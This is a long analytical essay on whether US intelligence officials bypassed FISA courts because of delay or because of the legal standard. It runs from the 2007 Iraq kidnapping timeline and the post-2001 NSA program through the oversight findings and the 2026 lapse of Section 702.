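Boyd was right about the law, because the decision belonged to the Attorney General, not the NSA's lawyer. Some Democrats at the hearing also overstated what the emergency provision allowed. Reyes suggested agencies could start monitoring and then decide within 72 hours whether to go to the court. Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland Democrat, said that in an emergency agencies did not need probable cause. Kenneth Wainstein, the assistant attorney general for national security, reminded the House Intelligence Committee that the probable cause requirement still applied.

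But the law does not explain why the discussion took more than four hours. The timeline does not identify the novel questions, so it is hard to judge whether they were difficult. Even if they were, the lawyers could have telephoned Gonzales at one o'clock and worked through them with him, or at least found out where he was while the discussion continued. Instead, the search for a signature began only after the discussion ended, so the two delays added up.

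The Washington Times (2007) blamed the delay on a FISA judge's ruling about wires in the United States. That explanation is less convincing because McConnell himself said in the August interview that a stay had postponed the ruling's effect until May 31, more than two weeks after the search. The lawyers may already have been worrying about the ruling, but they were not waiting for the court on May 15.

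### The search for a signature

At 5:30 p.m. the duty lawyer tried to reach Paul Clement, the solicitor general, who was acting attorney general while Gonzales attended a conference in Texas, but Clement had left for the day. The lawyer asked the department's command center to find Gonzales, and several calls to his staff followed before anyone could brief him. The timeline does not show when Gonzales came to the phone, so it is unclear how much of the remaining time was spent finding him and how much was spent explaining the request.

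The Attorney General was in Texas, but FISA also allowed other officials to approve emergency surveillance. The House Intelligence Committee staff listed an acting attorney general, the Deputy Attorney General and the assistant attorney general for national security. They said the deputy, Paul McNulty, had resigned the day before. Congress had already given the power to the assistant attorney general, but the Justice Department did not change its internal rules to let him use it until June 12.

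The staff memo says that the department tried all four without success, but the timeline records only an attempt to reach Clement and then the search for Gonzales. The memo also says the afternoon's discussion lasted more than five hours, when it lasted four hours and 22 minutes. Its criticism of the department's preparation is still persuasive. An office that handles emergencies should know every afternoon who can sign that evening, and the department clearly created urgency for itself by failing to update the rules.

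McConnell told the House Intelligence Committee that there was "no question" officials could have moved faster, at least "on the edges". If the NSA's preparation had still taken two hours and the last steps 20 minutes, but the Justice Department had needed only 30 minutes to brief an available official and get an answer, surveillance would have begun at 1:43 p.m., almost six hours earlier, under the same law.

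### Which delays a new law would have removed

More judges would not have saved any time on May 15, because nobody was waiting for a judge. A longer filing period would not have directly saved time either. Letting more officials sign might have saved most of the hour and 48 minutes spent finding and briefing Gonzales. Congress had already allowed this, but the department had not yet put the change into practice.

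Exempting communications between foreigners overseas from FISA would have saved much more time, because the NSA would not have needed to assemble probable cause, debate the emergency provision or find the Attorney General. Those steps filled the eight hours and 26 minutes between 10:52 a.m. and 7:18 p.m. Analysts would still have had to establish that the targets were abroad.

Both sides had identified a real cause of the delay. Either a narrower law or better handling of the existing one would have prevented most of it. The administration could fairly say that FISA had slowed the search, but it went too far in implying that nothing faster had been possible under the law.

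Reyes and McConnell also disagreed less about the remedy than the argument suggested. Reyes said he agreed that the government should not need a warrant for communications between foreigners abroad, wherever it intercepted them. A Democratic bill that summer contained such an exemption, though McConnell feared that other parts of its wording would involve the court again. McConnell also said he fully supported requiring a warrant for targets inside the United States. The kidnapping is therefore good evidence for exempting foreigners overseas, but it does little to show that the government needed to bypass the court for a phone in Maryland.

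The ACLU's *Parsing McConnell's FISA Lies* (2007) argued that the NSA could have intercepted the same communications outside the United States, where FISA would not have applied, especially since the American military was operating throughout Iraq. If so, the NSA had a lawful route that was faster than any version of the emergency procedure. However, the ACLU did not show that the agency had the necessary access, and officials in the middle of a search would presumably have used that access if they had it.

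The timeline does not show whether the delay led to any deaths, because it ends when surveillance begins and does not record whether anyone learned anything useful from it. Searchers later found one of the soldiers dead, and the other two were still missing when the timeline came out in September. Rescuers cannot know how long they have to save a hostage, so every avoidable hour matters. McConnell told the committee only that tight timelines "could cost us American lives".

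## Objections to the legal standard presented as objections to delay

Suppose that from October 2001 a FISA order had taken no time. A judge would have ruled as soon as an NSA analyst explained what she knew, with no paperwork, but would still have required probable cause and could still have refused the order. Would the officials who ran the post-2001 program have gone to this court?

We can't test whether officials would have used a court that ruled instantly, but they left a good deal of indirect evidence. They described the program's standard of proof in public, responded when a senator offered to lower FISA's standard, and eventually took the program to the FISA court between 2004 and 2007. They would probably have used an instant court for many individual targets, but it would have helped them little with the bulk collection of phone and Internet records.

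### A softer trigger

Hayden's remark in January 2006 that the program's trigger was "a bit softer" than FISA's, as well as quicker, was deliberate. Outside the Beltway's *Administration Defends NSA Spying, Further Confuses Issue* quotes him calling it "a subtly softer trigger" at the White House briefing five weeks earlier. A court that ruled instantly would have matched the program's speed but still applied FISA's stricter standard.

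Hayden also returned to the issue of proof when reporters questioned him after the January speech. One asked whether emergency approval could be as quick as a telephone call to the Attorney General, and Hayden replied that the Attorney General needed enough evidence to convince the FISA court. Another asked whether the volume of surveillance had made FISA unworkable. He said no, FISA was a less useful tool for detecting and preventing attacks. "If FISA worked just as well, why wouldn't I use FISA?" he asked, and dismissed the idea that he was trying to save typing. He also said he could not explain all of this in public, so he may have had practical reasons he did not disclose.

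It is hard to say how much weaker the standard in the first presidential order was than FISA's, because the order also used the words "probable cause". They differed partly in what had to be probable. FISA required probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, the October 2001 order allowed the NSA to intercept a call if one party was probably in Afghanistan. Read literally, it let the NSA listen to a nurse in Ohio calling her brother in Kabul, with no evidence against either of them. A judge applying FISA would have refused that request, however quickly he worked. The NSA said it chose only numbers with a link to terrorism, and the reference to Afghanistan was removed in January 2002, after the Taliban fell.

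The other difference was who decided whether the standard was met. A person who also wants the intelligence may apply the same wording less strictly.

### Senator DeWine's offer

On June 20, 2002, when the program was eight months old and still secret, Senator Mike DeWine, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill to lower FISA's standard from probable cause to reasonable suspicion. The change applied only to "non-United States persons", FISA's term for people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents (Congressional Record, 2002). An administration that found probable cause too demanding could be expected to welcome the bill.

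James Baker, who ran the Justice Department office that prepared FISA applications, gave the department's response at a Senate hearing on July 31. In *Statement of James A. Baker*, Baker (2002) wrote that the administration was "not prepared to support" the lower standard at that time. He worried that current investigations and prosecutions could suffer if the courts later found it unconstitutional. He also doubted that the change was necessary, because the probable cause standard might not have caused the department any difficulty. He was willing to support other changes to FISA, including a bill to cover foreign terrorists with no known link to a group.

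Baker also thanked Congress for extending the emergency filing period the previous December. He said the extension had let the department make "full and effective use" of the emergency provisions and act swiftly against terrorist threats.

His testimony complicates almost every account of the program. The official who knew most about FISA applications said that the emergency route worked quickly, which undercuts the complaint about delay, and that the standard might not be a problem, which undercuts the theory that officials needed a lower one. But he was talking about requests that reached his office, and the NSA's complaint was about leads it never sent there. He was also one of three Justice Department officials outside the FBI who learned of the program before May 2003. If he knew about it in July 2002, he could not have mentioned it at a public hearing.

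The Senate committee published a version of the statement without the key paragraphs on DeWine's bill. The Federation of American Scientists (2006), which drew attention to the two versions, did not know why they differed.

According to the History News Network, the episode became an embarrassment in January 2006, when the lawyer and blogger Glenn Greenwald noticed the contrast with Hayden's speech. Media Matters (2006) quotes Philip Heymann, a deputy attorney general under President Clinton, who said the only reason for the program was that officials wanted a lower standard than probable cause. He added that a member of Congress had offered them one and they had turned it down.

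Tasia Scolinos, a Justice Department spokeswoman, replied that Heymann had confused two standards. The program required a "reasonable basis" for believing that someone on the call belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group, which she said was essentially the same as FISA's probable cause standard. DeWine's "reasonable suspicion" standard was lower than both, and neither FISA nor the program used it.

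The wording of the first presidential order gives her some support. But her answer is hard to reconcile with Hayden's "softer", and she was speaking only about the part of the program that the government had admitted, the interception of calls and messages. The program did use something close to reasonable suspicion for phone records, which the government had not admitted collecting. This emerged from a classified report by five inspectors general, which the Justice Department (2015) released after the *New York Times* sued for it. When the government asked the FISA court in 2006 to approve the collection of phone records, it proposed letting analysts search them for a number's contacts if they had a "reasonable articulable suspicion" about that number, essentially the standard they had been using under the program. The court accepted this standard, as it had for Internet records in 2004,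 so the standard was not improper in itself. But until 2006 analysts had been applying it to phone records without the court's approval.

Heymann's conclusion was still too strong. DeWine's bill would have lowered the standard of proof but kept the requirement for a judge's approval, and it would not have changed the rules for Americans or for bulk collection. Officials who already had a program without those limits had little to gain from the bill, and supporting it would have invited questions about why they needed the change. Their refusal to support the bill is consistent both with wanting to avoid the court altogether and with Baker's stated reasons, which were sensible.

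### Checks that would have cost no time

Secrecy gave officials another reason to avoid the court, even if it could have ruled instantly, because every judge who heard an application would have learned something about the program. But the presiding judge already knew about it, and by June 2002 more than 500 people had clearance for it.

The White House also kept its legal reasoning from people who already knew the operational secrets. Robert Deitz, the NSA's general counsel, asked to see the Justice Department opinion supporting the program. David Addington, the vice president's counsel, refused but read Deitz a few paragraphs over a secure telephone line. In December 2003 the NSA's inspector general and deputy general counsel asked to see the opinion, and Addington refused them too. The inspector general told his own office that it was "strange" to run a secret program without learning the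 legal theory behind it, when everyone knew the program raised legal questions.

Handing over a memorandum takes a minute, so urgency cannot explain these refusals. The NSA's deputy general counsel understood that the White House regarded the opinion as confidential legal advice to the president, which is a normal reason for withholding a document. But the lawyers best able to compare the opinion with the NSA's activities could not read it. Other lawyers eventually made that comparison and found that the opinion did not match those activities.

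Officials also expected that Congress might refuse to amend FISA. In a letter reprinted in the Federalist Society's *Terrorist Surveillance and the Constitution*, constitutional scholars and former officials pointed to Gonzales's remark that an amendment would have been difficult or impossible to obtain. They argued that the administration could not claim both that Congress had authorized the program in September 2001 and that it had not asked Congress for fear of a refusal. A faster procedure would not have helped, whether Gonzales feared a refusal or, as he later said, exposure of the program.

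### The confrontation at the hospital

In the second half of 2003, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin of the Justice Department began to check John Yoo's opinions on the program. Goldsmith had just taken over the Office of Legal Counsel, where Yoo had worked, and Philbin had replaced Yoo as the Attorney General's adviser on the program. They found that Yoo had not accurately described some of the NSA's activities. He had also left out FISA's 15-day exception for declared wars, which suggests that Congress expected the law to apply in wartime. They took their concerns to the White House in December. James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, learned of the program early in 2004 and agreed with them.

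The public version of the inspectors general's report did not identify the disputed activities, but the NSA Office of the Inspector General did. It reported that the Office of Legal Counsel accepted three of the program's four kinds of collection but concluded that FISA and the criminal wiretap law prohibited the fourth, the bulk collection of Internet metadata. The NSA had reasoned that it did not "acquire" a message's metadata until an analyst selected it, so it could legally store everyone's records in the meantime.

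The program's presidential authorization was due to expire on March 11, 2004. On March 4, Attorney General John Ashcroft agreed with Comey about the legal problems, but he was hospitalized later that day with severe pancreatitis, and Comey became acting attorney general. On March 6, Goldsmith and Philbin told Addington and White House Counsel Gonzales that certain activities should stop. Gonzales asked for a "30-day bridge" so that Ashcroft could recover and sign the renewal himself, but Goldsmith would not recommend one. According to Comey, Vice President Cheney warned him on March 9 that refusing to certify the program would risk "thousands" of lives.

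The next evening, on the president's instructions, Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, went to Ashcroft's room in intensive care with the renewal in an envelope. Comey had heard they were coming and got there first, as did Goldsmith and Philbin. By Comey's account, Ashcroft told the visitors in strong terms that he shared the legal concerns, and then said it didn't matter, because Comey was the attorney general now. Gonzales and Card left after five minutes. Robert Mueller, the FBI director, arrived moments later and described Ashcroft in his notes as "feeble, barely articulate, clearly stressed."

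Bush signed the renewal the following morning with Gonzales's certification in place of the Attorney General's. The renewal stated that the president's powers as commander in chief overrode FISA and any other law that conflicted with the program. Comey, Goldsmith and Mueller drafted resignation letters. On March 12 Bush spoke to Comey and Mueller separately, and Comey got the impression that nobody had fully told the president about the department's objections. Gonzales still insisted on March 16 that the president had settled the legal question. According to the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community, Bush agreed the next day to stop or modify the activities that the department could not support. The NSA shut down the bulk collection of Internet metadata on March 26 and blocked access to what it had already stored.

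This dispute was about what the law allowed. Even a court that ruled instantly could have approved only what FISA permitted, and the department's own lawyers had just concluded that FISA prohibited this collection. Speed came into the argument only as a reason for the lawyers to sign. The White House had created their deadline by writing authorizations that lasted a few weeks, and it had known about their concerns since December.

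Cheney may sincerely have believed that stopping would cost lives. But the government then went without the bulk Internet records for 110 days, so the president evidently thought the risk was acceptable, or that losing the leadership of the Justice Department and the FBI would be worse.

### What happened when the program went to court

The Justice Department and the NSA started work at once on a lawful way to restore the Internet collection. They based it on a part of FISA written for devices that record which numbers or addresses a person contacts. Hayden met Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly on two Saturdays that summer to discuss it, and she signed the order on July 14. Officials told the inspectors general that they had obtained all the authority they wanted.

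The order did add outside control. It specified which data links the NSA could use, limited who could see the records, and required a log of every search. It also barred analysts from treating an American as a suspect solely for activities that the First Amendment protects. The NSA soon violated the order by collecting data it did not cover, and had to explain this to Kollar-Kotelly, who reluctantly renewed the order. The agency never had to satisfy a judge in this way under the presidential authorizations.

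Phone records followed in May 2006 because one of the telephone companies supplying them, worried about its legal position after the *Times* story, wanted a court to compel it. The government applied on May 23, the court approved the next day, and collection continued without a break. The legal provision it relied on had become broad enough only with the Patriot Act of October 2001, so the government could not have used it on the day the program began, but it could have tried within weeks. For more than four years, the government had something close to an instant court for phone records, yet it applied only after a company wanted an order.

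Moving the collection of content to the court took longer. The Justice Department considered it in July 2004 but made little progress until June 2005. The NSA feared losing flexibility and thought the FISA process could not handle the number of requests. It had also found that answering the court's and the department's questions about the metadata orders took analysts away from their targets. But the NSA Office of the Inspector General also attributes the hesitation to the Office of Legal Counsel's finding in May 2004 that the warrantless collection of content was lawful, which left "no pressing need" to find an alternative. If officials had objected only to the court's slowness, they would have had more reason to look for a faster way of using it.

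The order of January 2007 took 18 months of work. In it, Judge Malcolm Howard let NSA officials make the probable cause findings for foreign targets, but not for domestic ones. After Judge Roger Vinson ruled that spring that the court must make those findings itself, the NSA could no longer keep up. It had been collecting from about 11,000 foreign numbers and addresses under the program, but the total fell to about 3,000 under the court's orders.

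These foreign targets are the best evidence that the complaint about speed was sincere. Howard and Vinson both required probable cause, and differed mainly in who had to find it and how much paperwork that took. Some of the missing 8,000 targets may have lacked evidence a judge would accept. But the NSA would probably have been glad to use a court for most of them if it ruled instantly and needed no documents.

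The traditional order for domestic targets caused no similar loss because there were so few of them, but under it the NSA took considerably longer to add a number than before. By January 2009, only one number or address was still under collection.

### Thousands of short-lived leads

The best defense of the program is that delay and the legal standard cannot be separated at a large enough scale. Suppose a suspected terrorist calls an unknown number, and an analyst would need three days of checking to establish probable cause. If the phone's owner throws it away after two days, the analyst cannot meet the standard in time, even if a judge could rule immediately. The law is then both too slow and requires too much proof. With thousands of such numbers, even the leads that do meet the standard may become useless before anyone can write them up. The NSA said that ordinary applications took an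 average of four to six weeks from the time it sent them to the Justice Department until data arrived.

This argument is serious, and it fits the foreign targets. The program took on about 34,700 foreign numbers and addresses in a little over five years, or 18 a day, and analysts did not have to prepare a formal file for any of them. Mike McConnell estimated in 2007 that a court filing took 200 staff hours per number. At that rate, documenting them all would have occupied about 655 people full time, a third of the number of NSA employees who ever had clearance for the program, not counting the work of renewing orders.

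The workload explanation does not fit the domestic targets. There were about 3,000 in the same period, which would have required about 57 people at McConnell's rate. More importantly, the NSA was already preparing a file on each one for a manager's approval, so these leads could be documented. If Scolinos was right that the program required essentially the same proof as FISA, an official could have shown the same file to a judge, and delay was the only obstacle. If the file would not have satisfied a judge, the objection was to the standard. The government's defenders sometimes gave both explanations, but they cannot both be the main reason for the same target.

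The honest remedy for the analyst with a phone number that expires in two days was to ask Congress for a lower standard for brief surveillance, perhaps with strict time limits. Congress might have agreed, and DeWine was already proposing part of this change.

A court can also oversee large-scale surveillance by approving a procedure and reviewing how officials use it, as the FISA court did for phone records in 2006 and for foreign targets in January 2007. It can allow for emergencies too. In March 2009, after learning that the NSA had been checking phone records daily against thousands of numbers that did not meet the required standard, the court made the agency seek approval for each search. The agency could search first only to protect against an imminent threat to life, and then had to tell the court by the end of the next business day.

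## Whether skipping warrants produced time-sensitive results

If officials skipped the courts to save time, some of their successes should have depended on the time they saved. A success supports the argument from speed only if the information came in time and the fastest lawful route would have delivered it too late. Suppose the NSA starts monitoring a suspect's phone on Monday without a court order, and the FBI arrests him three months later. The surveillance may have been essential to the case, but if an order obtained on Wednesday would have led to the same arrest, the NSA didn't need to skip the court.

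Reviewers with security clearances examined the post-2001 program and the bulk phone records program that grew out of it, and found very few successes that depended on speed. The same argument continues over Section 702 of FISA, which Congress enacted in 2008 to let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual court orders. The FBI searches that material for information about Americans without a warrant.

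### What the inspectors general found

In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review the post-2001 program. They interviewed about 200 people and read thousands of documents. David Addington, Andrew Card, John Ashcroft, John Yoo and George Tenet, who had all played important parts in the program, declined to be interviewed or did not reply.

Hayden called the program an "early warning system" and cited cases in which he said it had helped to disrupt al-Qaeda operatives. Senior CIA officials said it gave them information they could not get before. Hayden and the NSA's deputy director also valued knowing that somebody was watching communications between the United States and terrorists abroad. That reassurance has some value even when analysts find nothing, but it comes from covering the right targets, and a few days' delay in adding one would not have destroyed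 it.

FBI agents and analysts who worked with the program's reports generally supported it, but only as "one tool of many". Most of its leads had no connection to terrorism, though many agents thought the chance of finding a useful one justified checking them all. Some complained that the leads contained too little detail. Field office managers said the FBI did not prioritize leads properly, so an urgent one could presumably wait behind routine ones. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the program had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

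The longer classified report, which the Justice Department released in 2015, includes two FBI attempts to count useful leads. In 2004 the FBI examined a sample of the leads it had received since 2001 and judged that 1.2 percent had made a significant contribution. A lead met that standard if it helped identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or develop an informant, whether or not the matter was urgent. In 2006 the FBI reviewed the leads that came from intercepted content between August 2004 and January 2006 and found none that met the standard. Robert Mueller, the FBI director, told the inspectors general that a low "percentage of hits" did not make a program worthless. He had a point, since one prevented attack could justify thousands of wasted inquiries, but that argument still requires evidence of a prevented attack.

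CIA analysts told the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community that they relied more on other sources, which were more timely and easier to use, and that many of the program's reports were vague or lacked context. Too few analysts had clearance for the program, because the CIA had at first given it disproportionately to senior managers. Those with clearance had too many other priorities and received no formal training beyond an initial briefing.

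Secrecy therefore used up some of the time that skipping the court had saved. The NSA could begin listening quickly, but the information then had to reach someone who was allowed to read it and understood what it meant. The Justice Department's inspector general cited the restrictions on FBI agents as one reason the program should have moved to the FISA court sooner. The court also works in secret, but if it had supervised the program, officials would not have needed to hide the program's existence from so many of the people it was supposed to help.

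### How much the missing examples prove

Most intelligence officials the inspectors general interviewed had difficulty naming a specific case in which the program had directly contributed to a counterterrorism success. The public report mentions several cases in which the program may have contributed but does not describe them because they were classified. When the longer version came out in 2015, Roll Call's *Declassified Report Questions Value of Warrantless Wiretaps* relayed the *New York Times*'s summary, which said that many officials had struggled to identify any attack the program had thwarted.

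The government has good reasons to hide urgent successes, so a lack of public examples would not show that there were none. If it described how it caught one terrorist, others could learn which phones to avoid. It might also need to protect an informant or a foreign intelligence service.

The absence of reported successes is stronger evidence that a program had none if successes would probably have been reported. In a hypothetical case, a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a program produced urgent successes, and a 30 percent chance that officials could describe one in public if it did. If she hears of none, she should lower her estimate to about 41 percent. If instead reviewers with access to the secret files would have had an 80 percent chance of finding such a success, and they report that they found none, her estimate should drop from 50 percent to about 17 percent.

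The inspectors general had that access, but they could also have missed successes. The CIA did not routinely record whether the program's reports had helped an operation. Analysts often did not know that an NSA report came from the program, because the NSA disguised the source. Prevention is also hard to detect, since a warning that leads the FBI to question a man who then quietly abandons his plans may never be recorded as a success.

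These difficulties make it hard to say that the program achieved nothing. But they do little to support the claim that speed was essential, because officials who make that claim should have at least one case in mind, even if they can describe it only to a judge in private.

### Judge Leon's search for an urgent case

In 2013, a judge asked for a case in which the warrantless bulk collection of phone records had produced a time-sensitive result. The FISA court had approved the collection since 2006 under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a provision for obtaining business records relevant to an investigation. Phone companies sent the NSA their customers' call records every day. Analysts started with a suspicious number and traced its contacts, then the contacts of those contacts, and sometimes one step further.

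The FBI could also use a subpoena or similar demand to ask a phone company for the records of a particular number. The government argued that its own database was faster. This was plausible, since the NSA could trace a network in a single search, while tracing it through several companies might take many separate requests, each made only after the previous one was answered.

Larry Klayman, a conservative lawyer, sued after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the program in June 2013. In *Klayman v. Obama*, decided that December, Judge Richard Leon held that the program was probably unconstitutional. He understood the government to be arguing that it needed to investigate faster than other methods would allow, so he looked for evidence that the speed had mattered.

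The FBI had offered three examples. In the first, agents discovered a plot at an early stage, investigated it, and then searched the phone records to check for missed connections. In the second, they apparently used the records only after arresting the suspect, to learn about his foreign contacts. In the third, which concerned a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway, the records revealed an unknown phone number belonging to one of the plotters. Leon found no sign that the records had been urgently needed in any of these cases, and wrote that the government had not cited one instance in which the records stopped an imminent attack or helped with "any objective that was time-sensitive in nature".

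The subway investigation was urgent because the bombers were days away from attacking. But the FBI already knew about the plot because the NSA, under Section 702, had intercepted an email from one of them to an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan. This is probably the best public example of warrantless surveillance producing a result in time. The NSA caught the email because it was already monitoring the Pakistani address. Whether the government could have had an ordinary FISA order in place before the email arrived depends on when it first learned of the address and how many other addresses it was trying to cover.

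Leon also noted that the government could have asked to show him classified evidence privately but chose not to. This makes the missing examples more significant, though not conclusive, because lawyers sometimes hold back sensitive evidence from an early hearing, particularly if they expect to win on other grounds.

Eleven days later, federal judge William Pauley dismissed a similar lawsuit in *ACLU v. Clapper* and accepted the same three cases as evidence that the program worked. The judges disagreed partly because Pauley was satisfied that the records had been useful, while Leon wanted to know whether they had helped when time was short. An appeals court set aside Leon's order in 2015 because the plaintiffs had not sufficiently shown that the NSA had collected their records, which left the disagreement about speed unresolved.

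### Reviewers with access to the secret files

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, studied the phone records program with access to classified briefings. In its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), it found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also knew of no case in which the program directly contributed to discovering an unknown plot or disrupting an attack.

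In one case, the program arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent several thousand dollars to al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The NSA passed on his number in 2007 and the FBI arrested him in 2010, so it seems very unlikely that taking a few days to get a subpoena would have mattered.

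The board also considered the example behind Hayden's claim that the post-2001 program would have detected some of the September 11 hijackers. At a Senate hearing in May 2006, he had named Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. Al-Mihdhar had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000. According to the board, the government was already monitoring the safe house and could have traced the calls without everyone's phone records. The main failure was that agencies did not share what they knew. The calls also took place more than a year before the attacks, so the government had enough time for any FISA application but did not realize it should apply.

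President Obama's own review group reached a similar conclusion in *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013). It wrote that the information from the phone records had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could have obtained it "in a timely manner" with ordinary orders. The group had direct experience of intelligence work, since its members included Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA.

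The government replied that stopping an attack was too narrow a test. Investigators could also use the records to rule out an American connection to a foreign plot, for instance, and then concentrate on other leads. The government argued on appeal that a program need not have stopped a particular attack to be reasonable. Rachel Brand, who dissented from parts of the oversight board's report, wrote that a preventive program needed a longer view, and seven years may indeed be short compared with the lifetime of such a program. These are good reasons for keeping a tool that might be needed one day. But officials had defended this tool partly by citing past successes, and the public accounts of those successes were not always reliable. In 2020, a federal appeals court that examined the classified record in Moalin's case said officials had given a misleading impression of how important the phone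 records had been.

NSA analysts also ran few searches. In 2012 they started from fewer than 300 different phone numbers, less than one a day. In January 2014 Obama ordered analysts to get the FISA court's approval before searching for each number, except in an emergency. The bulk program continued under that rule until Congress ended it in November 2015. Requiring a judge's approval to search data the government already held therefore did not make the database unusable, although the standard for approval was only reasonable suspicion.

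### Whether the FBI could wait for a warrant

Under Section 702, the FISA court approves general rules for surveillance once a year, and officials then choose the individual targets. The targets must be foreigners the agencies reasonably believe are abroad. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target in Pakistan emails someone in Ohio, the government may keep the email, and the FBI can later search for it using the Ohio person's name or email address. The dispute over warrants is about these searches of material the government has already collected.

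Supporters of Section 702 often defend the searches by citing the value of the whole program. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that agencies used it "every single day" to thwart terrorist attacks, stop fentanyl traffickers and identify spies. Michigan Public (2026) reported the government's claim that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Even if true, these claims mostly concern monitoring foreigners, which agencies could still do without a warrant if Congress required one for searches about Americans. When the oversight board reviewed Section 702 in 2023, its members agreed that the program was valuable but split three to two over requiring court approval for searches.

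National security officials contend that a warrant rule would "slow or weaken" intelligence work, in the words of Defense One (2026). Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in December 2023 that a warrant requirement would amount to a "de facto ban". He said that many applications would fail the legal standard, and that the rest would require scarce staff, a long filing and time that the government often did not have. Only the second of these reasons concerns delay, since the first is an objection to the legal standard.

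Wray's best-known example, which he gave in 2024, was a case from the previous year in which the FBI learned that a foreign terrorist had been in contact with someone it believed to be in the United States. A search of the Section 702 data revealed how serious and urgent the threat was. Less than a month later, the FBI stopped the suspect, who had identified targets and acquired the means to attack them. Outsiders cannot say whether waiting a few days for a warrant would have been dangerous, because they do not know how soon he meant to act. But contact with a terrorist probably falls short of probable cause, so a warrant requirement might have blocked the search however quickly the court worked.

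The main warrant proposals did allow for emergencies. An amendment that failed in the House in April 2024 in a 212–212 tie would have exempted searches when there was an imminent threat of death or serious injury, searches to which the person had consented, and some searches for malicious software. But FBI agents may not know there is an emergency until they have searched. In Wray's example, the search revealed the urgency, so the agents might not have qualified for the emergency exception beforehand.

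Searches for victims' names raise a similar problem. If Chinese hackers have broken into a hospital's computers, the FBI may want to search for the hospital's name to find out how, but it will have no probable cause to believe that the hospital has done anything wrong. The consent exception helps when the FBI knows whom to ask, but less when it has hundreds of possible victims and is trying to work out which are in danger.

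The number of warrants the FBI would need depends on whether the law requires one for every search or only for reading the results. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* gives the FBI's count of searches for Americans as 119,383 in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. If every search in 2025 had required a warrant, the FBI would have needed 7,413, or about 20 a day. That is more than three times the number of FISA applications the whole government filed in 2006. Under a narrower proposal by Senators Richard Durbin and Mike Lee, agents could have searched without a warrant but would have needed one to read the messages they found. Supporters cited FBI data from before 2024 showing that agents read the content after fewer than 2 percent of searches. At that rate, 7,413 searches would produce fewer than 150 warrant applications a year, or about three a week. The true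 share may be higher now, since the FBI has presumably cut many of its least useful searches.

The FBI tightened its internal approvals for searches, and Congress wrote those approvals into law in 2024. Since 2022, the number of searches has fallen by about 95 percent in two years, yet the government still describes Section 702 as indispensable, so most of the abandoned searches were probably not urgent. A warrant requirement would go further, because it could block searches that agents consider important.

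In April 2026 the House passed a bill with a weaker check than a warrant. McDaniel (2026) reported that it would have required a lawyer's approval before certain reviews of Americans' information and a written justification for each search. The Senate instead sent back a 45-day extension of the existing law.

### What happened when the law expired

The extension ran out on June 12, 2026. The day before, the House rejected a further short extension by 218 votes to 198, with 19 conservatives joining 199 Democrats against it, according to *Spy Power Extension Fails as Conservatives Demand Privacy Reforms* (McKinnon, 2026). Some members wanted more privacy protections. Many Democrats objected to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official with little intelligence experience, as acting director of national intelligence.

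Supporters of the law predicted serious harm. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he prayed there would be no "serious calamity on our shores" in the following weeks, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Judiciary Committee, told News From The States that there would be lawsuits and "a very real possibility" that collection would stop for a time. The ACLU expected no immediate consequences.

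Collection did not stop. The FISA court had approved the program's rules for another year in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explained that orders and directives already in force remained valid until their own expiration dates, even though the law that had authorized them no longer existed. Companies that obeyed them also kept their legal protection. Grassley's fear had some basis, because a company might still have refused to cooperate. But in 2008, after Yahoo resisted a directive issued under an expired surveillance law, the FISA court ruled that it could still enforce such directives.

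*World Cup, America 250 face new risk with spy law lapse* (Reilly and Tiron, 2026) reported that five days after the expiry, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the situation "a high-risk proposition" but said that telephone companies were still cooperating "so far". Later that month he told Fox News' *SEE IT* that "there has not been a lapse", though he warned that cooperation could end at any point. The government's surveillance powers still had nine months to run, so agencies did not lose their intelligence when Congress missed the deadline.

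Reilly and Tiron also described a plot against a mixed martial arts event at the White House on June 14, two days after the expiry. The FBI arrested several people after a relative of one of them tipped off the bureau. The case shows that some plots come to light without surveillance, but it provides little evidence of what Section 702 might have found elsewhere.

Three senior officials, including the attorney general and the CIA director, asked Congress in November to restore the law. They warned that delay would put lives at risk, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Five months after the law expired, they were still describing future harm. This doesn't show that the program is unnecessary, because it never stopped. Collection continued through the summer, which disproved only the prediction that it would quickly collapse.

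Some senators had also prepared for a real gap. On June 6, Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Grassley asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have agencies list the targets they might lose, look for other ways to monitor them and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. The senators wanted this done "in a lawful and constitutional manner", but an order that bypassed FISA inside the United States would probably revive the legal dispute of 2001. Unlike the officials who designed the post-2001 program, Cotton and Grassley raised the problem before the deadline and asked about alternatives first.

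The gap would open on March 17, 2027, when advocates and reporters expect the current authorization to end. After that, the government would generally need an ordinary FISA order for each target whose messages it collected inside the United States. The FISA court could not realistically process hundreds of thousands of such applications, given how much foreign coverage the NSA lost in 2007 with far fewer targets. The complaint about volume is sound here, but it concerns foreigners abroad, and few advocates of a warrant rule want to require individual warrants for them.

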